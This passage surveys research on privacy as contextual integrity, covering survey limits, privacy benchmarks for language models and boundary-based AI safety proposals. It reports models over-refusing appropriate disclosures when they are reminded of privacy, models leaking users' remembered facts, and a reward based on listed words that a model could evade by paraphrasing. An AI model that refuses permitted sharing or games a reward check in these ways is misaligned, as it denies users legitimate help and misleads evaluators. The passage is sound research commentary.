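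A small group may hardly appear in a survey's answers. If 37 people answer a question, about two of them will come from a group that makes up 5% of the population. Apthorpe and colleagues recruited their respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and the sample was younger and better educated than the American population. McDonald and Forte complain that norms suit the people who are freest to help make them, and this complaint also applies to surveys.

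Researchers who compare groups do find differences. Taft summarises a survey about internet-connected toys in which older parents were less willing than younger ones to accept data collection, either because they held different norms or because they understood the toys differently. *Privacy Norms within the Internet of Things Using Contextual Integrity*, based on interviews with 19 pairs of parents and young adults, also describes norms that differ between generations.

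Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025), in *What's Privacy Good for?*, asked 400 students about 14 possible harms, including discrimination and manipulation, from hypothetical AI systems that inferred personal data to predict who would drop out of a course or make the best employee. Women, older students and non-white students were generally more concerned, though their worries varied with the data and the setting. Fearing harm from a practice is different from thinking it breaks a norm, so these answers don't show that the groups hold different norms. But they support Gajavalli and colleagues' argument that asking about harms can reveal problems that a majority's norms would hide.

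Dylan Rogers and colleagues held discussions in marginalised communities in the coal regions of Pennsylvania. Taft reports that people there valued privacy highly but felt forced to consent to giving up information to receive assistance and services. This complicates the finding about consent. A well-off respondent who reads "with the owner's consent" may imagine a free choice, while someone who depends on benefits may imagine a form she has to sign to receive them, so the two could rate the same vignette differently without disagreeing about any norm.

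Some people are missing from these surveys because no vignette is about them. Apthorpe and colleagues asked only about information on a device's owner, and left children, spouses, roommates and guests to later studies. Taft describes a preliminary study of posts on an online forum for nannies, who reported accepting cameras at work if they understood the purpose and could use the same monitoring themselves. A survey about owners would not have revealed these conditions.

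Survey averages are therefore a poor basis for a presumption when a practice puts a minority at risk. An evaluator could survey that minority separately and treat strong objections from its members as a reason to begin a moral evaluation, even if the overall average is favourable.

Surveys might also help evaluators notice norm drift. In Apthorpe and colleagues' survey, the 36% of respondents who owned a smart device were slightly more accepting than the rest, but the differences were at most 0.17, and no condition had a negative average among non-owners and a positive one among owners. This is mildly reassuring, although the owners may have been more relaxed about privacy before they bought a device. Repeating the survey over the years, as Apthorpe and colleagues recommend, would show whether people's answers change, but not whether a change reflects acceptance or resignation.

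### Who draws up the contexts

These surveys can't settle which context a flow belongs to, because the researchers decide that before anyone answers. Apthorpe and colleagues treat the smart home as a context, although a home is a place, and the recipients in their survey range from the owner's doctor to the local police. They drew up the lists from academic research and press coverage. Employers are not among the recipients, so the results are little help in judging the wellness app, even though the survey covered sleep monitors and sleeping habits.

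Adding employers would produce a rating for the app, but someone would still have to describe its wearer as an employee, a patient or a customer. Researchers could test how much the label matters by varying it at random while keeping the facts the same. If the ratings stayed the same, disputes about how to individuate contexts would matter less than critics suppose. If the ratings changed, the results would show how sensitive people are to the label, but not which label is correct.

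Two recent surveys about AI assistants vary the role from which participants judge a flow of information. In *It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025), participants took the part of the sender, the subject or the recipient, with either an AI or a human passing on the information, and accepted or rejected nine ways of disclosing it. *CIDER* (2026), a dataset of disclosure preferences that developers could use to judge AI models, uses the same three roles and also compares AI with human sharing. Researchers can use this design to check whether the subject accepts what the sender accepts. The *CIDER* survey had 169 participants, about 28 for each combination of role and messenger. Because 71% of the participants had already used AI agents, they may be a poor guide to what everyone else expects.

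Roles can overlap even in a familiar setting. Respondents to the education survey approved of a professor sharing a student's test result with a teaching assistant, but not with other students. Yet a teaching assistant may also be a student. When Shvartzshnaider and colleagues allowed for such overlaps, 138 of the 1,096 flows that lacked majority approval were possible under the approved norms. All these conflicts disappeared under the simplifying assumption that nobody had two roles. Contexts are also easiest to tell apart under that assumption.

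Some apparent inconsistencies may be sensible. Most respondents would let a teaching assistant report a struggling student's attendance to the professor, and let the professor report it to the head of department. Only 17% would let the assistant report it directly to the head. Shvartzshnaider and colleagues' software flagged this as a conflict, but a professor can decide whether the head needs to know. If respondents had this in mind, they were treating the sender as important, as contextual integrity does.

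### What people say and what they do

In Tran and colleagues' survey, 82% of users rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances. Sceptics call this kind of gap the privacy paradox and conclude that people care less about privacy than they claim.

Martin and Nissenbaum reply that people adjust their behavior to details of the situation that general survey questions leave out. *Breaking the Privacy Paradox* adds that the supposed paradox depends on a particular conception of privacy. If privacy means secrecy, a woman who asks a chatbot about a lump in her breast has given up some privacy, whatever she says in a survey. If it means appropriate flow of information, she can want an answer from the chatbot and still object to an insurer reading her question.

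This reply doesn't fully explain why the ChatGPT users disclosed sensitive things, because on average they doubted that their conversations would remain private. Perhaps the help seemed worth the risk, or they had nobody else to ask. Their disclosures don't prove that they accepted wider sharing, and their answers about sharing would have poorly predicted what they typed.

The same caution applies to the hospital's evaluators, who needed to know how many patients would stay away if researchers could read their records. Some patients who say in a survey that they would avoid the hospital will come anyway when they are ill, so a trial period would be better evidence.

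### What agreement can settle

A survey in the town where doctors tell the husband first might well find overwhelming support for the custom, perhaps even among wives. That would show that the norm exists, but not that it is legitimate.

A divided survey also does not prove that the moral evaluation is indeterminate. Rule's objection concerns conscientious analysts who know the same facts and still disagree, and survey respondents are not in that position. The people who tested Apthorpe and colleagues' questionnaire took no more than 15 minutes, and each participant rated 82 flows, which allows about 11 seconds per flow. Some of their disagreement might disappear if they had more time or knew more about the devices. People who quickly agree that a practice is wrong might also come to disagree after considering its benefits.

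Surveys show that agreement varies greatly from one flow to another, and an evaluator could vary the strength of the presumption for existing norms accordingly. Anyone who wanted to break a norm that nearly everyone shares, including the people most at risk, would need a strong justification. If opinion is split, there is hardly a settled norm to protect, so she could treat the flow as one that no norm covers and go straight to the moral evaluation. But many more verdicts would then depend on that evaluation, which critics consider the least determinate stage. If she required two-thirds agreement before applying a presumption, she would have none for 996 of the 1,411 flows in the education survey.

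## Language models asked to apply contextual norms

Researchers use several benchmarks, which are standard tests with answer keys, to check whether language models handle personal information properly. An evaluator can admit that no settled norm covers a flow, but someone who writes a benchmark needs an answer to every question. They have to decide which context each question belongs to, which norm governs it and which answer is right. Critics of contextual integrity doubt that anyone can settle these matters in a principled way, so researchers' decisions are evidence about the objections. The behaviour of models and people when a question is less clear-cut than its answer key is also evidence.

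### How researchers wrote the answer keys

Early benchmarks based on Nissenbaum's theory include ConfAIde (2023), PrivacyLens (2024) and CI-Bench (2024). In *Position* (2025), Shvartzshnaider and Duddu checked these three benchmarks and six related works against the theory's four theses.

| Thesis | Works that met it, out of nine | What the others did |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy is appropriate flow | 1 | Counted leaks of sensitive data, minimised data or checked compliance with rules |
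| Appropriate flows conform to contextual norms | 0 | Used statutes, survey answers, annotators or simple directives in place of norms |
| Five parameters define the norms | 7 | Used only some parameters, or none |
| Moral evaluation tests whether norms are legitimate | 0 | Did not mention it |

Most of the nine treated a context as the setting of a single task, such as planning a trip. An evaluator can judge a norm by the ends of a social sphere, but a task has only a goal, so "appropriate" tends to become "useful for the task". Yet information can be very useful for a task and still be inappropriate, as an applicant's pregnancy might be when an employer's assistant screens job applicants.

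Laws, survey answers and court rulings are imperfect substitutes for norms. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu point out that photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate her privacy. They regard survey answers as a starting point for finding norms, although Shvartzshnaider's 2016 survey of students treated majority answers as norms. According to *Privacy Conductor* (2026), the benchmark PrivaCI-Bench takes its correct answers from real court decisions. If it included the Beijing Internet Court's judgment, a model would lose marks for concluding that Tencent had violated Huang's privacy.

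This standard is demanding, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept that a test of whether a model knows medical privacy law is useful even if it fails the standard. They want researchers to describe such work as inspired by contextual integrity, not as a measure of it. They suggest identifying the norms through deliberation among academics, officials and industry professionals. That would be slow, and the panel they describe leaves out patients and other people whose information the norms would govern.

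Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) raise a newer objection in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*. They argue that software based on contextual integrity usually encodes fixed norms, taken from legal codes, crowdsourced answers or researchers' own judgement, while real norms keep changing. They also reviewed 31 papers and 11 tools for protecting what people type into chatbots. More than three-quarters of the papers and all of the tools offered a method meant for every use of a chatbot.

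The review shows how general the methods are, but it does not measure how quickly they become outdated as norms change. American law on wiretapping suggests that a delay in updating them can matter, since a key based on Supreme Court rulings would have marked warrantless taps as acceptable until 1967. But a fixed key has an advantage when norms change for bad reasons. One written before doorbell cameras became common would still mark constant recording as a departure from the norm, even if people had become used to it.

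Ganesh and colleagues recommend separate versions of chatbots for separate uses, such as ChatGPT Health, which keeps health conversations apart from the rest. This fixes the context in advance, which works well for a question about a rash but less well when the user asks how much to tell her manager about it.

### The same flow in different words

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also warn that a model may change its verdict when someone repeats a question, paraphrases it or lists the possible answers in another order. Several of the nine works averaged repeated answers, but none tested the effect of paraphrasing the question or reordering the possible answers.

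Later experiments suggest that the wording of instructions matters a good deal. In *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, Yi, Suciu and colleagues (2025) tested three models on 986 scenarios adapted from PrivacyLens and 540 adapted from ConfAIde. The original scenarios were all inappropriate flows, so a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything. Yi and colleagues gave each one an appropriate counterpart and asked the models whether it was okay to share the information. They then added one of two instructions. The table gives the percentage of appropriate ConfAIde flows that each model approved.

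| Model | No added instruction | Told to consider privacy norms | Told to share as much as possible while respecting privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.2% | 33.0% | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.7% | 57.0% | 68.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.9% | 68.9% | 78.5% |

Under every instruction, at least 98.6% of the flows that a model approved were appropriate according to the key. The instructions mainly changed how many acceptable flows the models refused. A reminder to consider privacy norms cut Claude's approvals by more than half, though it should make little difference to a judge who is already applying those norms. Even encouragement to share made Claude and Gemini more reluctant than the plain question did. Perhaps the word "privacy" alone made them cautious, in which case they were treating privacy as secrecy.

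One could object that these instructions change the question, but paraphrasing alone, which should not change it, moved a combined score for wrong approvals and wrong refusals by up to 9.8 points out of 100.

Models can also be inconsistent when the wording stays the same. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested assistants that remember earlier conversations. They invented ten users, each with about 147 remembered facts, and asked models to write messages for them, such as a loan application to a bank. The application should mention the user's income but not his weight. One message to a financial aid office mentioned a change in blood pressure medication, and another to a personnel department included the case number of a divorce.

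When GPT-5 wrote one message for each of 40 tasks, it revealed 9.6% of the facts in places where they did not belong. When it wrote five versions of each message, the figure rose to 25.1%. Some increase was likely, because a fact counted as leaked if any version revealed it. If the same facts had leaked every time, the figure would have stayed at 9.6%. If every fact had been equally likely to leak, it would have reached 1 − (1 − 0.096)^5, or about 40%. The actual figure was between the two, so some facts leaked more readily than others, but chance also played a part.

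Stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's leaks, but they also made it leave out facts the recipient needed. *BenchPreS*, a benchmark for remembered preferences, found a similar trade-off. The models that followed users' preferences most faithfully also applied them more often where they were inappropriate.

### When the question leaves something out

In one PrivacyLens scenario, an insurance agent sends her clients' insurance information to a coworker in a direct message on Slack, a workplace chat service. PrivacyLens's answer key labels this inappropriate. Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled it appropriate, on the assumption that the company's security rules allowed such messages. Either answer could be right: insurance offices would struggle to operate if colleagues never discussed clients, but the agent might be gossiping.

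The scenario has an entry for each of the five parameters, but the entry for the transmission principle, "reply a Slack direct message", describes a channel rather than a condition such as confidentiality. An evaluator who applied the theory carefully would ask about the condition before giving a verdict.

Yi and colleagues tested how extra information affects models. Gemini initially scored 76.8 on the PrivacyLens scenarios. Adding irrelevant details, such as an alumnus's achievements in environmental science, changed the score by between −5.0 and +4.8 points, while adding facts about whether the person had consented raised it to 95.3.

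People also agreed more when they had the relevant facts. The six researchers took 180 scenarios, each with a short version and an expanded one. Three of them judged each version independently, and none saw both versions of the same scenario. They grouped the added facts into nine kinds, such as consent and the recipient's authority. All nine kinds reduced disagreement about inappropriate flows, and seven reduced it for appropriate flows.

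These results show that missing facts caused much of the instability, but not that the original answer key was right. The researchers had a language model write the additions and told it to make appropriate flows more appropriate and inappropriate flows more inappropriate. They forbade words that would give the answer away, but the added facts still favoured the key's answers. Someone could just as easily add to the Slack scenario that the coworker was taking over the agent's clients, and most people would then probably approve. The short version therefore has no single right answer.

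Mentioning consent can also settle a question too easily. A model that approved whenever a scenario included someone's consent would do well on the expanded scenarios, but it would also approve of a form that poor people have to sign to receive benefits.

Yi and colleagues recommend that an assistant lacking a relevant fact ask the user for it, but knowing what to ask is harder. They had models explain their verdicts and searched the explanations for unstated assumptions, such as that the recipient was authorised. Supplying a fact helped about as much whether or not the explanation had assumed it. A model's explanation is therefore a poor guide to what it needs to know in a particular case.

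Sometimes the context itself is missing. *IDP-Bench* (2026) cites CI-Bench's finding that models could recognise a context but tended to struggle when a conversation changed context or covered several topics. A user who moves from discussing a tax return to discussing the divorce behind it would create this difficulty even if they left out no facts.

### Whether models agree with people

A model's verdicts could be consistent and still poorly reflect what people think. In *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges*, Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) asked 94 Americans to rate the helpfulness and privacy of replies that GPT-5 had written in 90 PrivacyLens scenarios. At least five people rated each reply. Five language models, including GPT-5, answered the same questions five times each.

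The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|
| People rating the same reply | 0.36 |
| One model rating the same reply five times | 0.88 to 0.98, depending on the model |
| All five models together | 0.78 |

These figures combine helpfulness with privacy. The figure for people may also overstate how much they disagreed, because most of them liked most replies, and a few dissenting ratings can then sharply lower this kind of score. But some disagreements were plainly about privacy. In one scenario, GPT-5 put a temporary password in an email. Two participants thought this was acceptable, and others objected that nobody should email passwords. In another, three participants objected to including children's names in a request to a childcare support network, and two did not.

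Each participant rated whether a reply respected privacy norms and whether it respected their own preferences. Ratings reached opposite ends of the scale in 30% of scenarios for norms and 11% for preferences, although one would expect people to differ less about shared norms than about personal preferences. The comparison is rough because the two questions used different answer labels, but it doesn't suggest that participants saw the norms alike.

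The participants took 47 minutes on average to assess five scenarios and explain their ratings in writing, or about nine minutes per scenario. Taking this much time makes them more like the conscientious analysts in Rule's objection than the smart home respondents were, although nobody asked them to work through the three layers of the moral evaluation.

Models do better when researchers compare them with the average human judgement. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation* (2025) asked people and models to rate how private texts were. The models agreed with the average human rating more closely than people agreed with one another. In a follow-up, *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (2026), a small model's agreement with the average rating was 0.74. Its agreement with individuals was 0.51, slightly below the 0.54 between individuals.

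Rating a text is easier than judging an information flow because the rater can ignore who will receive the text. This may be why Wu and colleagues found a weaker match even with average judgments, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.68. A model that reproduces average judgments also misses what they miss, such as the pupils who are in danger if a school sends their marks home.

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these comparisons. In 3,516 assessments, 599 people compared pairs of replies by AI agents and marked whether each reply leaked sensitive information. Two people who judged the same reply agreed 78% of the time, or 0.56 after a correction for chance. Four 2026 models from OpenAI and Google agreed with one another a little less, at 0.47. When the models could read people's comments on two other replies in the same scenario, their agreement rose to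 0.71.

Judges who read the same comments will give more similar verdicts whether or not the comments are right, so Tamber and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with labels they had written themselves for 60 replies. The models' agreement with these labels rose from 0.45 without comments to 0.54 with comments on only the other reply in the pair. The majority verdict of the human annotators matched the researchers' labels at only 0.62, so calling either set of labels correct means choosing between the annotators and the researchers.

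### Three causes of an unstable answer

A model may give unstable answers because it is weak, because the question leaves something out, or because people differ about the norm. Any of these could make the answers vary when the same question is repeated, so telling them apart takes other comparisons.

| Test | If the model is weak | If the question is underspecified | If people differ about the norm |
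|---|---|---|---|
| Ask people the same question | People agree, and the model differs from them | People disagree | People disagree |
| Add the missing facts | The model still makes mistakes | People and models converge | People still disagree |
| Retrain the model and keep the question the same | Its answers may improve | It may learn to guess what the key assumes | It may learn to take one side |

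*CIMemories* provides good evidence of a weakness in the model because of how Mireshghallah and colleagues made the answer key. They had GPT-5 decide which facts suited each task while playing each of Westin's three types of consumer, answering ten times in each role. They kept a label only if all the answers agreed. GPT-5 later revealed a quarter of the facts in tasks for which it had consistently marked them as inappropriate. A dispute about norms can't explain this, because GPT-5 was the only judge. The instructions may have contributed, because they included a direction to take the user's memories into account and didn't mention privacy.

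*Privacy Collapse* (2026) supports the same diagnosis. After training that made it more helpful, a model became worse at telling necessary facts from inappropriate ones. For example, it might mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application. The scenarios and their norms had not changed, so the training must have caused the decline.

Some of the models' errors in Wu and colleagues' study were equally plain. In one scenario, Emily asked for advice on finding a job and GPT-5 replied with news of someone else's interview. Four of the five people who rated the reply noticed that it didn't answer her, but all five models rated it helpful every time.

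Yi and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence for the second cause, because they added facts and then measured agreement among both models and people. It is a weaker test of the third, because the human judges were six colleagues who had designed the study together and might agree about a norm that the public disagrees about.

Members of the public disagreed in Wu and colleagues' study even though they saw whole email threads and meeting notes. Some interpreted the scenarios differently, so missing facts may still have contributed. Researchers could separate disagreement about the facts from disagreement about the norm by showing a varied group of people both the short and the expanded scenarios. Any disagreement that remained after the facts were clear would probably be about the norm, though further discussion might still change some minds.

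The consistency of a model's verdicts is therefore weak evidence of whether a question has a determinate answer. GPT-5 was erratic about facts it had consistently labelled inappropriate, and Wu and colleagues' five models were steady about replies that people disagreed on. A user who sees an assistant give the same verdict five times could easily mistake a contested norm for a settled one.

### Training models towards a key

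Training can make models much more consistent. The 2025 study *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* used about 700 artificial examples to train models to reason about what they should disclose. Inappropriate disclosures fell substantially, and the improvement carried over to PrivacyLens. The study describes contextual integrity as the question of what information is appropriate to share while carrying out a task, so it too replaces the social sphere with a task.

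Its reward depended on whether listed words appeared in the model's output. If "divorce" was on the list, a model could avoid the penalty by writing that the user's marriage had ended. Tamber and colleagues instead based the reward on the assessment of a judge model that was given people's comments on the same scenario. They measured the share of replies that included everything the task required without leaking sensitive information.

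| Small model | Before training | Reward from listed words | Reward from human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9% | 24.1% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 25.7% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 19.1% | 21.9% | 32.6% |

GPT-5.5, the best of the large models, scored 63.2%, or 70.7% when instructed to protect privacy. Tamber and colleagues chose hard scenarios, keeping only those in which models had leaked something. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because the judges scoring the results had also read human comments.

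Human comments don't settle what to do when people disagree. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that the disagreement may be inherent to the problem rather than noise. They told their judge, a small language model, to treat the comments as guidance and use its own judgement, so the model chose between the annotators' views when they were split.

*PrivacyReasoner* (2026) predicts what each user would want instead of applying a shared norm. This suits an assistant handling its owner's secrets, but it doesn't help when the owner wants to pass on information about someone who would object.

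The other way is to leave the disputed cases out. In *CIMemories*, an average task had labels for about 90 of a user's 147 facts, and the remaining 38% had none because GPT-5's answers had conflicted or it had declined to choose. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) complains that a large part of the published dataset lacks labels, and these exclusions may be the reason. Leaving these cases out is sensible if the aim is to count flagrant leaks, but even a perfect score is then no evidence of how a model handles the cases where contextual integrity is hardest to apply.

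Even a complete answer key that everyone agrees on could be wrong. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum use the term "conceptual overfitting" for forcing a complex concept to fit whatever data is convenient. They are writing about AI systems that claim to detect things such as emotions, but the warning also applies to legitimacy, because statutes and majority opinions are convenient substitutes for it. In the town where doctors tell the husband first, researchers could collect thousands of consistent answers and train a model to match them all, and the model would then give every wife's diagnosis to her husband.

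Researchers could make such mistakes easier to find by scoring a model against several answer keys, such as one from the law, one from a general survey and one from the people whose information is at stake. But the wives in this case might give the same answers as everyone else, so someone would still have to do the moral evaluation.

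## What the objections imply for AI safety targets built on boundaries

An assistant that learned every privacy norm in the doctors' town would learn the unjust ones too. Some AI safety researchers hope to avoid this kind of problem with boundary-based safety targets, which give AI systems much less to learn. These targets leave out most of human ethics and require only that a system not cross the boundaries of people or groups except in permitted ways. These researchers mostly had catastrophes such as war and pandemics in mind, rather than products such as sleep trackers. But whoever writes such a target still has to decide whose boundaries count and which crossings to permit, and similar decisions have caused trouble throughout the debate about contextual integrity.

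### A small part of morality

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022) that game theory and bargaining theory lack a concept of boundaries. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* lists his examples, which include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall around a computer network and a national border. Critch suggests, as speculation, that very different agents could agree to respect boundaries because the concept has a fairly objective meaning, whereas preferences vary between agents.

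His mathematics builds on the Markov blanket, an idea from statistics. The Markov blanket of a set of variables is the smallest set of other variables that, once known, leaves nothing more to learn about the first set from any remaining variable. In a simple model of a cell, the membrane is the Markov blanket of the interior, so someone who knew the membrane's exact state could not improve her estimate of what was happening inside by studying the fluid outside.

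Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) divides the world at each moment into the interior of a living system (V, for viscera), its environment (E), an active boundary through which it acts (A) and a passive boundary through which it perceives (P). He then measures leaks inward (infiltration) and outward (exfiltration). Infiltration is the information that passes from the environment into the interior and the actions without going through the passive boundary, written I(V′, A′; E | V, A, P), where a prime marks the next moment. It is zero if knowing E as well as V, A and P would not improve a prediction of V′ and A′. If a woman changes her mind after hearing an argument, the information came in through her ears, so this is perception, whereas a device that altered her neurons directly would infiltrate.

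Critch adds that a living system makes decisions that maintain this arrangement. He also allows that a boundary can be crossed without being violated, as when two single-celled paramecia open their membranes to exchange DNA, each through its own decision-making process.

David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, wants to use boundaries in safety specifications for powerful AI. *boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* collects his statements from 2022 and 2023. His "deontic sufficiency hypothesis" is that people can write down a set of features of possible futures, each scored at zero or below, such that keeping them all near zero would very probably prevent an existential catastrophe. He hopes that most of these features can be defined in terms of boundary violations. He doesn't expect the list to cover everything good. For instance, it would not protect anyone from cancer,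 because a tumour grows inside the patient's Markov blanket. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a Q&A, he agrees that clean air and water would probably need their own requirements.

Dalrymple has described two ways to use such a list. Developers could keep a powerful system isolated and use it only to plan limited tasks, accepting only plans that verifiably meet the safety criteria. Later, a "night-watchman" AI could guard everyone's boundaries and otherwise leave people alone, so that everyone could have their own AI systems without going to war. He acknowledges that everything would then depend on the night-watchman never failing.

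### Where social norms come in

Critch warns that he does not use "boundary" to mean just any constraint or social norm. The location of a person's skin, for example, does not depend on what her neighbours think. If AI systems could protect people using only facts like this, they would avoid most of the objections to contextual integrity.

Deciding which boundary crossings to permit still requires norms. Dalrymple's example is a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumour. A system that protected boundaries too zealously would block the surgery, so it needs what he calls boundary protocols, but he says he does not see how to fill in their mathematical details. Critch's paramecia example suggests starting with whether the crossing respected the other party's own way of deciding. That works for a patient who is awake and understands the operation. If she is unconscious after a car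 crash, the surgeon relies on a convention about what unconscious people would want. When an employee clicks "I agree" to use a sleep tracker, people have to decide what the click counts as.

Anyone who builds a safety target on boundaries also has to decide whose boundaries count. A commenter on the exchange with Dalrymple pointed out that property and community borders depend on law and custom, which vary widely. The commenter also asked when a baby gets a boundary, whether euthanasia always violates one, and how much of a toxin one person may give another. Carbon dioxide from someone's breath is presumably fine, and a little alcohol may be too.

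The wellness app shows how much a safety target built on boundaries depends on norms. The tracker takes readings from a sleeping employee's body, so its sensor at least comes near a physical boundary. But the weekly report goes from the app company's computers to the employer's through two firewalls, and the owners of both have agreed to let it through. A system that protected only skins and firewalls would not flag the report. To flag it, the system would need a boundary around the employee's personal information. An informational norm has to define that boundary, because nothing in a data centre's wiring marks which records belong inside it.

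### Aligning AI with norms directly

Other researchers would start with norms. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems should act appropriately for the community and the task at hand, so an assistant may swear when helping to write comedy but not in a kindergarten. They think societies hold together despite real disagreement because they have courts, legislatures and norms for managing conflict, and that the usual aim of aligning AI with human values wrongly assumes people share some deep objective. They describe contextual integrity as "broadly compatible" with their theory and, like Nissenbaum, draw on Walzer.

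In their account, a norm exists where widespread and customary approval and disapproval encourage some behaviour. They imagine many communities and companies adapting a common base model to their own norms, while its provider remains responsible for fundamental safety.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise training AI to satisfy people's preferences, partly because preferences change and partly because oppressive surroundings can shape them. They would align each system with standards suited to its social role. A good assistant, for example, respects its user's values but refuses to harm other people on the user's behalf. In their view, the people a system affects should negotiate these standards. Where they can't, developers should use the standards those people would have agreed on.

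Tan and colleagues base a norm's authority on fair agreement, whereas Leibo and colleagues define norms by what people in fact approve and punish. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that slavery was once considered appropriate, and they see no neat match between what is appropriate and what is morally good. An AI that had learned only what was appropriate in this sense could therefore carry out contextual integrity's comparison of flows with norms but not its moral evaluation, so in the doctors' town it would tell the husband first.

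### Can statistics find the right boundary?

Evaluators struggle to say where health care stops and employment begins. Markov blankets are attractive partly because a computer might find boundaries in data, without anyone having to argue about what medicine is for.

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by the philosopher Jelle Bruineberg and three co-authors, distinguishes two ideas that share the name "Markov blanket". "Pearl blankets", after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, are features of a statistical model and help people do calculations with it. "Friston blankets", after the neuroscientist Karl Friston, are supposed to be real boundaries between living things and their surroundings. The paper argues that the mathematics of Pearl blankets does not establish that Friston blankets exist.

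A Markov blanket is always the blanket of something, so someone has to choose what is inside before a computer can find the boundary. In a 2013 simulation, Friston let particles move around until they formed a blob, then took the eight most densely connected particles as the inside and identified the blanket around them. The result looked rather like a cell with a membrane, but Friston had chosen how many particles to put inside. He had also counted only electrochemical influences between particles, although they exerted mechanical forces on each other too. Bruineberg and colleagues found no justification for that restriction.

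Their own example is a doctor testing a patient's knee reflex. The patient's spinal neurons can fire because the hammer struck or because her brain sent a command. Suppose a modeller treats the brain's command as the inside. The spinal neurons belong to its blanket because the command affects them. The hammer belongs to it too, because once we know that the neurons fired, learning that the hammer struck makes it less likely that the brain caused the firing. The patient's statistical boundary therefore includes the doctor's hammer. Adding tendons and muscle fibres to the model would move the boundary.

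Methods for finding blankets have since improved. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), by Beck and Ramstead, presents algorithms that can find moving boundaries in data, such as the edge of a flame. Earlier methods mostly looked for a structure that held on average over the long run. This partly answers Bruineberg and colleagues, because a modeller no longer has to pick out the inside by hand, but she still has to choose what to measure and what kind of model to fit. *Design, Cups, and Blankets. A Free-Energy-Principle-Based Approach to Product Design* (2026), which applies the method to everyday objects, notes that the method assumes linear relationships with bell-curve noise. The paper's technical results depend on the mathematics and the algorithm, and it treats whether the blanket is a real physical surface as a separate question of interpretation.

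Better algorithms also can't determine which boundaries matter. A commenter on the compilation cites a result that boundaries are everywhere in complex systems. If so, finding one is no reason to protect it. Critch's measure of leaks can rule out some candidates, such as a line down the middle of a person, which would leak enormously because each half constantly affects the other. His requirement that a living system make decisions to preserve itself excludes flames and teacups. But a cell, a woman, her family and the firm that employs her may all qualify, and the last three can disagree about how her sleep data should be used.

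The parallel with contexts fails for bodies. Modellers may disagree about whether a contact lens or the air in someone's lungs is part of her, but any sensible model puts her heart inside, so a bullet through it is a violation under all of them. The same defence worked for clear cases in contextual integrity, but it covers a much larger share of the relevant cases here, because Dalrymple mainly wants to prevent killing. He also expects people to help build the AI's model of the world, so he doesn't need a way to identify blankets without human judgement. Bruineberg and colleagues were criticising philosophers who drew large conclusions about mind and life from a statistical tool, and an engineer who treats the blanket as a tool can accept nearly all of their argument.

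The objection becomes stronger again as the target moves from bodies to property, data and communities, and it also applies to norm-based proposals. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a system can often infer its context from the choice of app, since someone who opens a comedy-writing app wants comedy. An assistant can infer very little from the wellness app, because employees, their employer and the app company each have a different idea of what it is for. Leibo and colleagues also say that when one person's customised AI deals with somebody else, the norms of the group apply. With the wellness app, it is hard to say whether the group is a workforce or a set of patients.

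### Protecting what people already have

Dalrymple's favourite target in early 2023 was to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings". If "boundaries" is read broadly enough to include Critch's fences and firewalls, this target creates a presumption in favour of whoever is already inside them.

Suppose the employer has stored two years of sleep figures behind its firewall, and an employee asks its AI assistant to give her a copy of hers or delete them. An assistant that guarded the firewall would refuse, even if the employer should never have had the data. The woman with the pay spreadsheet had a similar problem, but she could break the norm. The employee can't get into a locked database, so an unjust boundary that software enforces may last longer than one that depends on colleagues' disapproval.

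A rule against crossing boundaries also ignores harm that people suffer because someone withdraws. A commenter on the compilation imagined an AI that ran the whole economy until people had forgotten how to, then stopped and let them starve. It would have crossed nobody's boundary. The compiler replied that abandoning people after promising to support them would be a kind of theft. That is plausible, but it depends on what the AI had promised. If nobody wrote the promise down, people would have to infer it from what they had come to expect, so the target would still depend on a norm of support.

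The charge of conservatism is weaker against the core of the proposal. Land and data are unequally distributed, but everyone has one body, and the people most at risk of violence are often those with little else to protect. Dalrymple's night-watchman would also do more than freeze present holdings. It would score the world by its worst-off citizen, counting both violations of her boundaries and any shortfall in her basic access to natural resources.

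In an invented case, a landowner with a fenced well scores 0 and a neighbour without water scores −8. Letting the neighbour through the fence would violate the landowner's boundary slightly, lowering the landowner's score to −2 and raising the neighbour's to −1. A rule never to cross a fence leaves the worst score at −8. Under Dalrymple's formula, opening the gate is better because it raises the worst score to −2, so the formula doesn't automatically favour the owner. The result still depends on how someone scored thirst against trespass, which is the familiar problem of weights.

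Norm-based proposals are more vulnerable to these objections. Leibo and colleagues cite research showing that women volunteer, and are asked to volunteer, more often than men for the dull tasks that keep an organisation running, so a considerate norm can still be unfair. They hope competition will help, because users can leave a community whose AI tolerates harmful discrimination, but they add that this works best when leaving is easy. An employee would struggle to leave her employer's wellness app without looking for another job.

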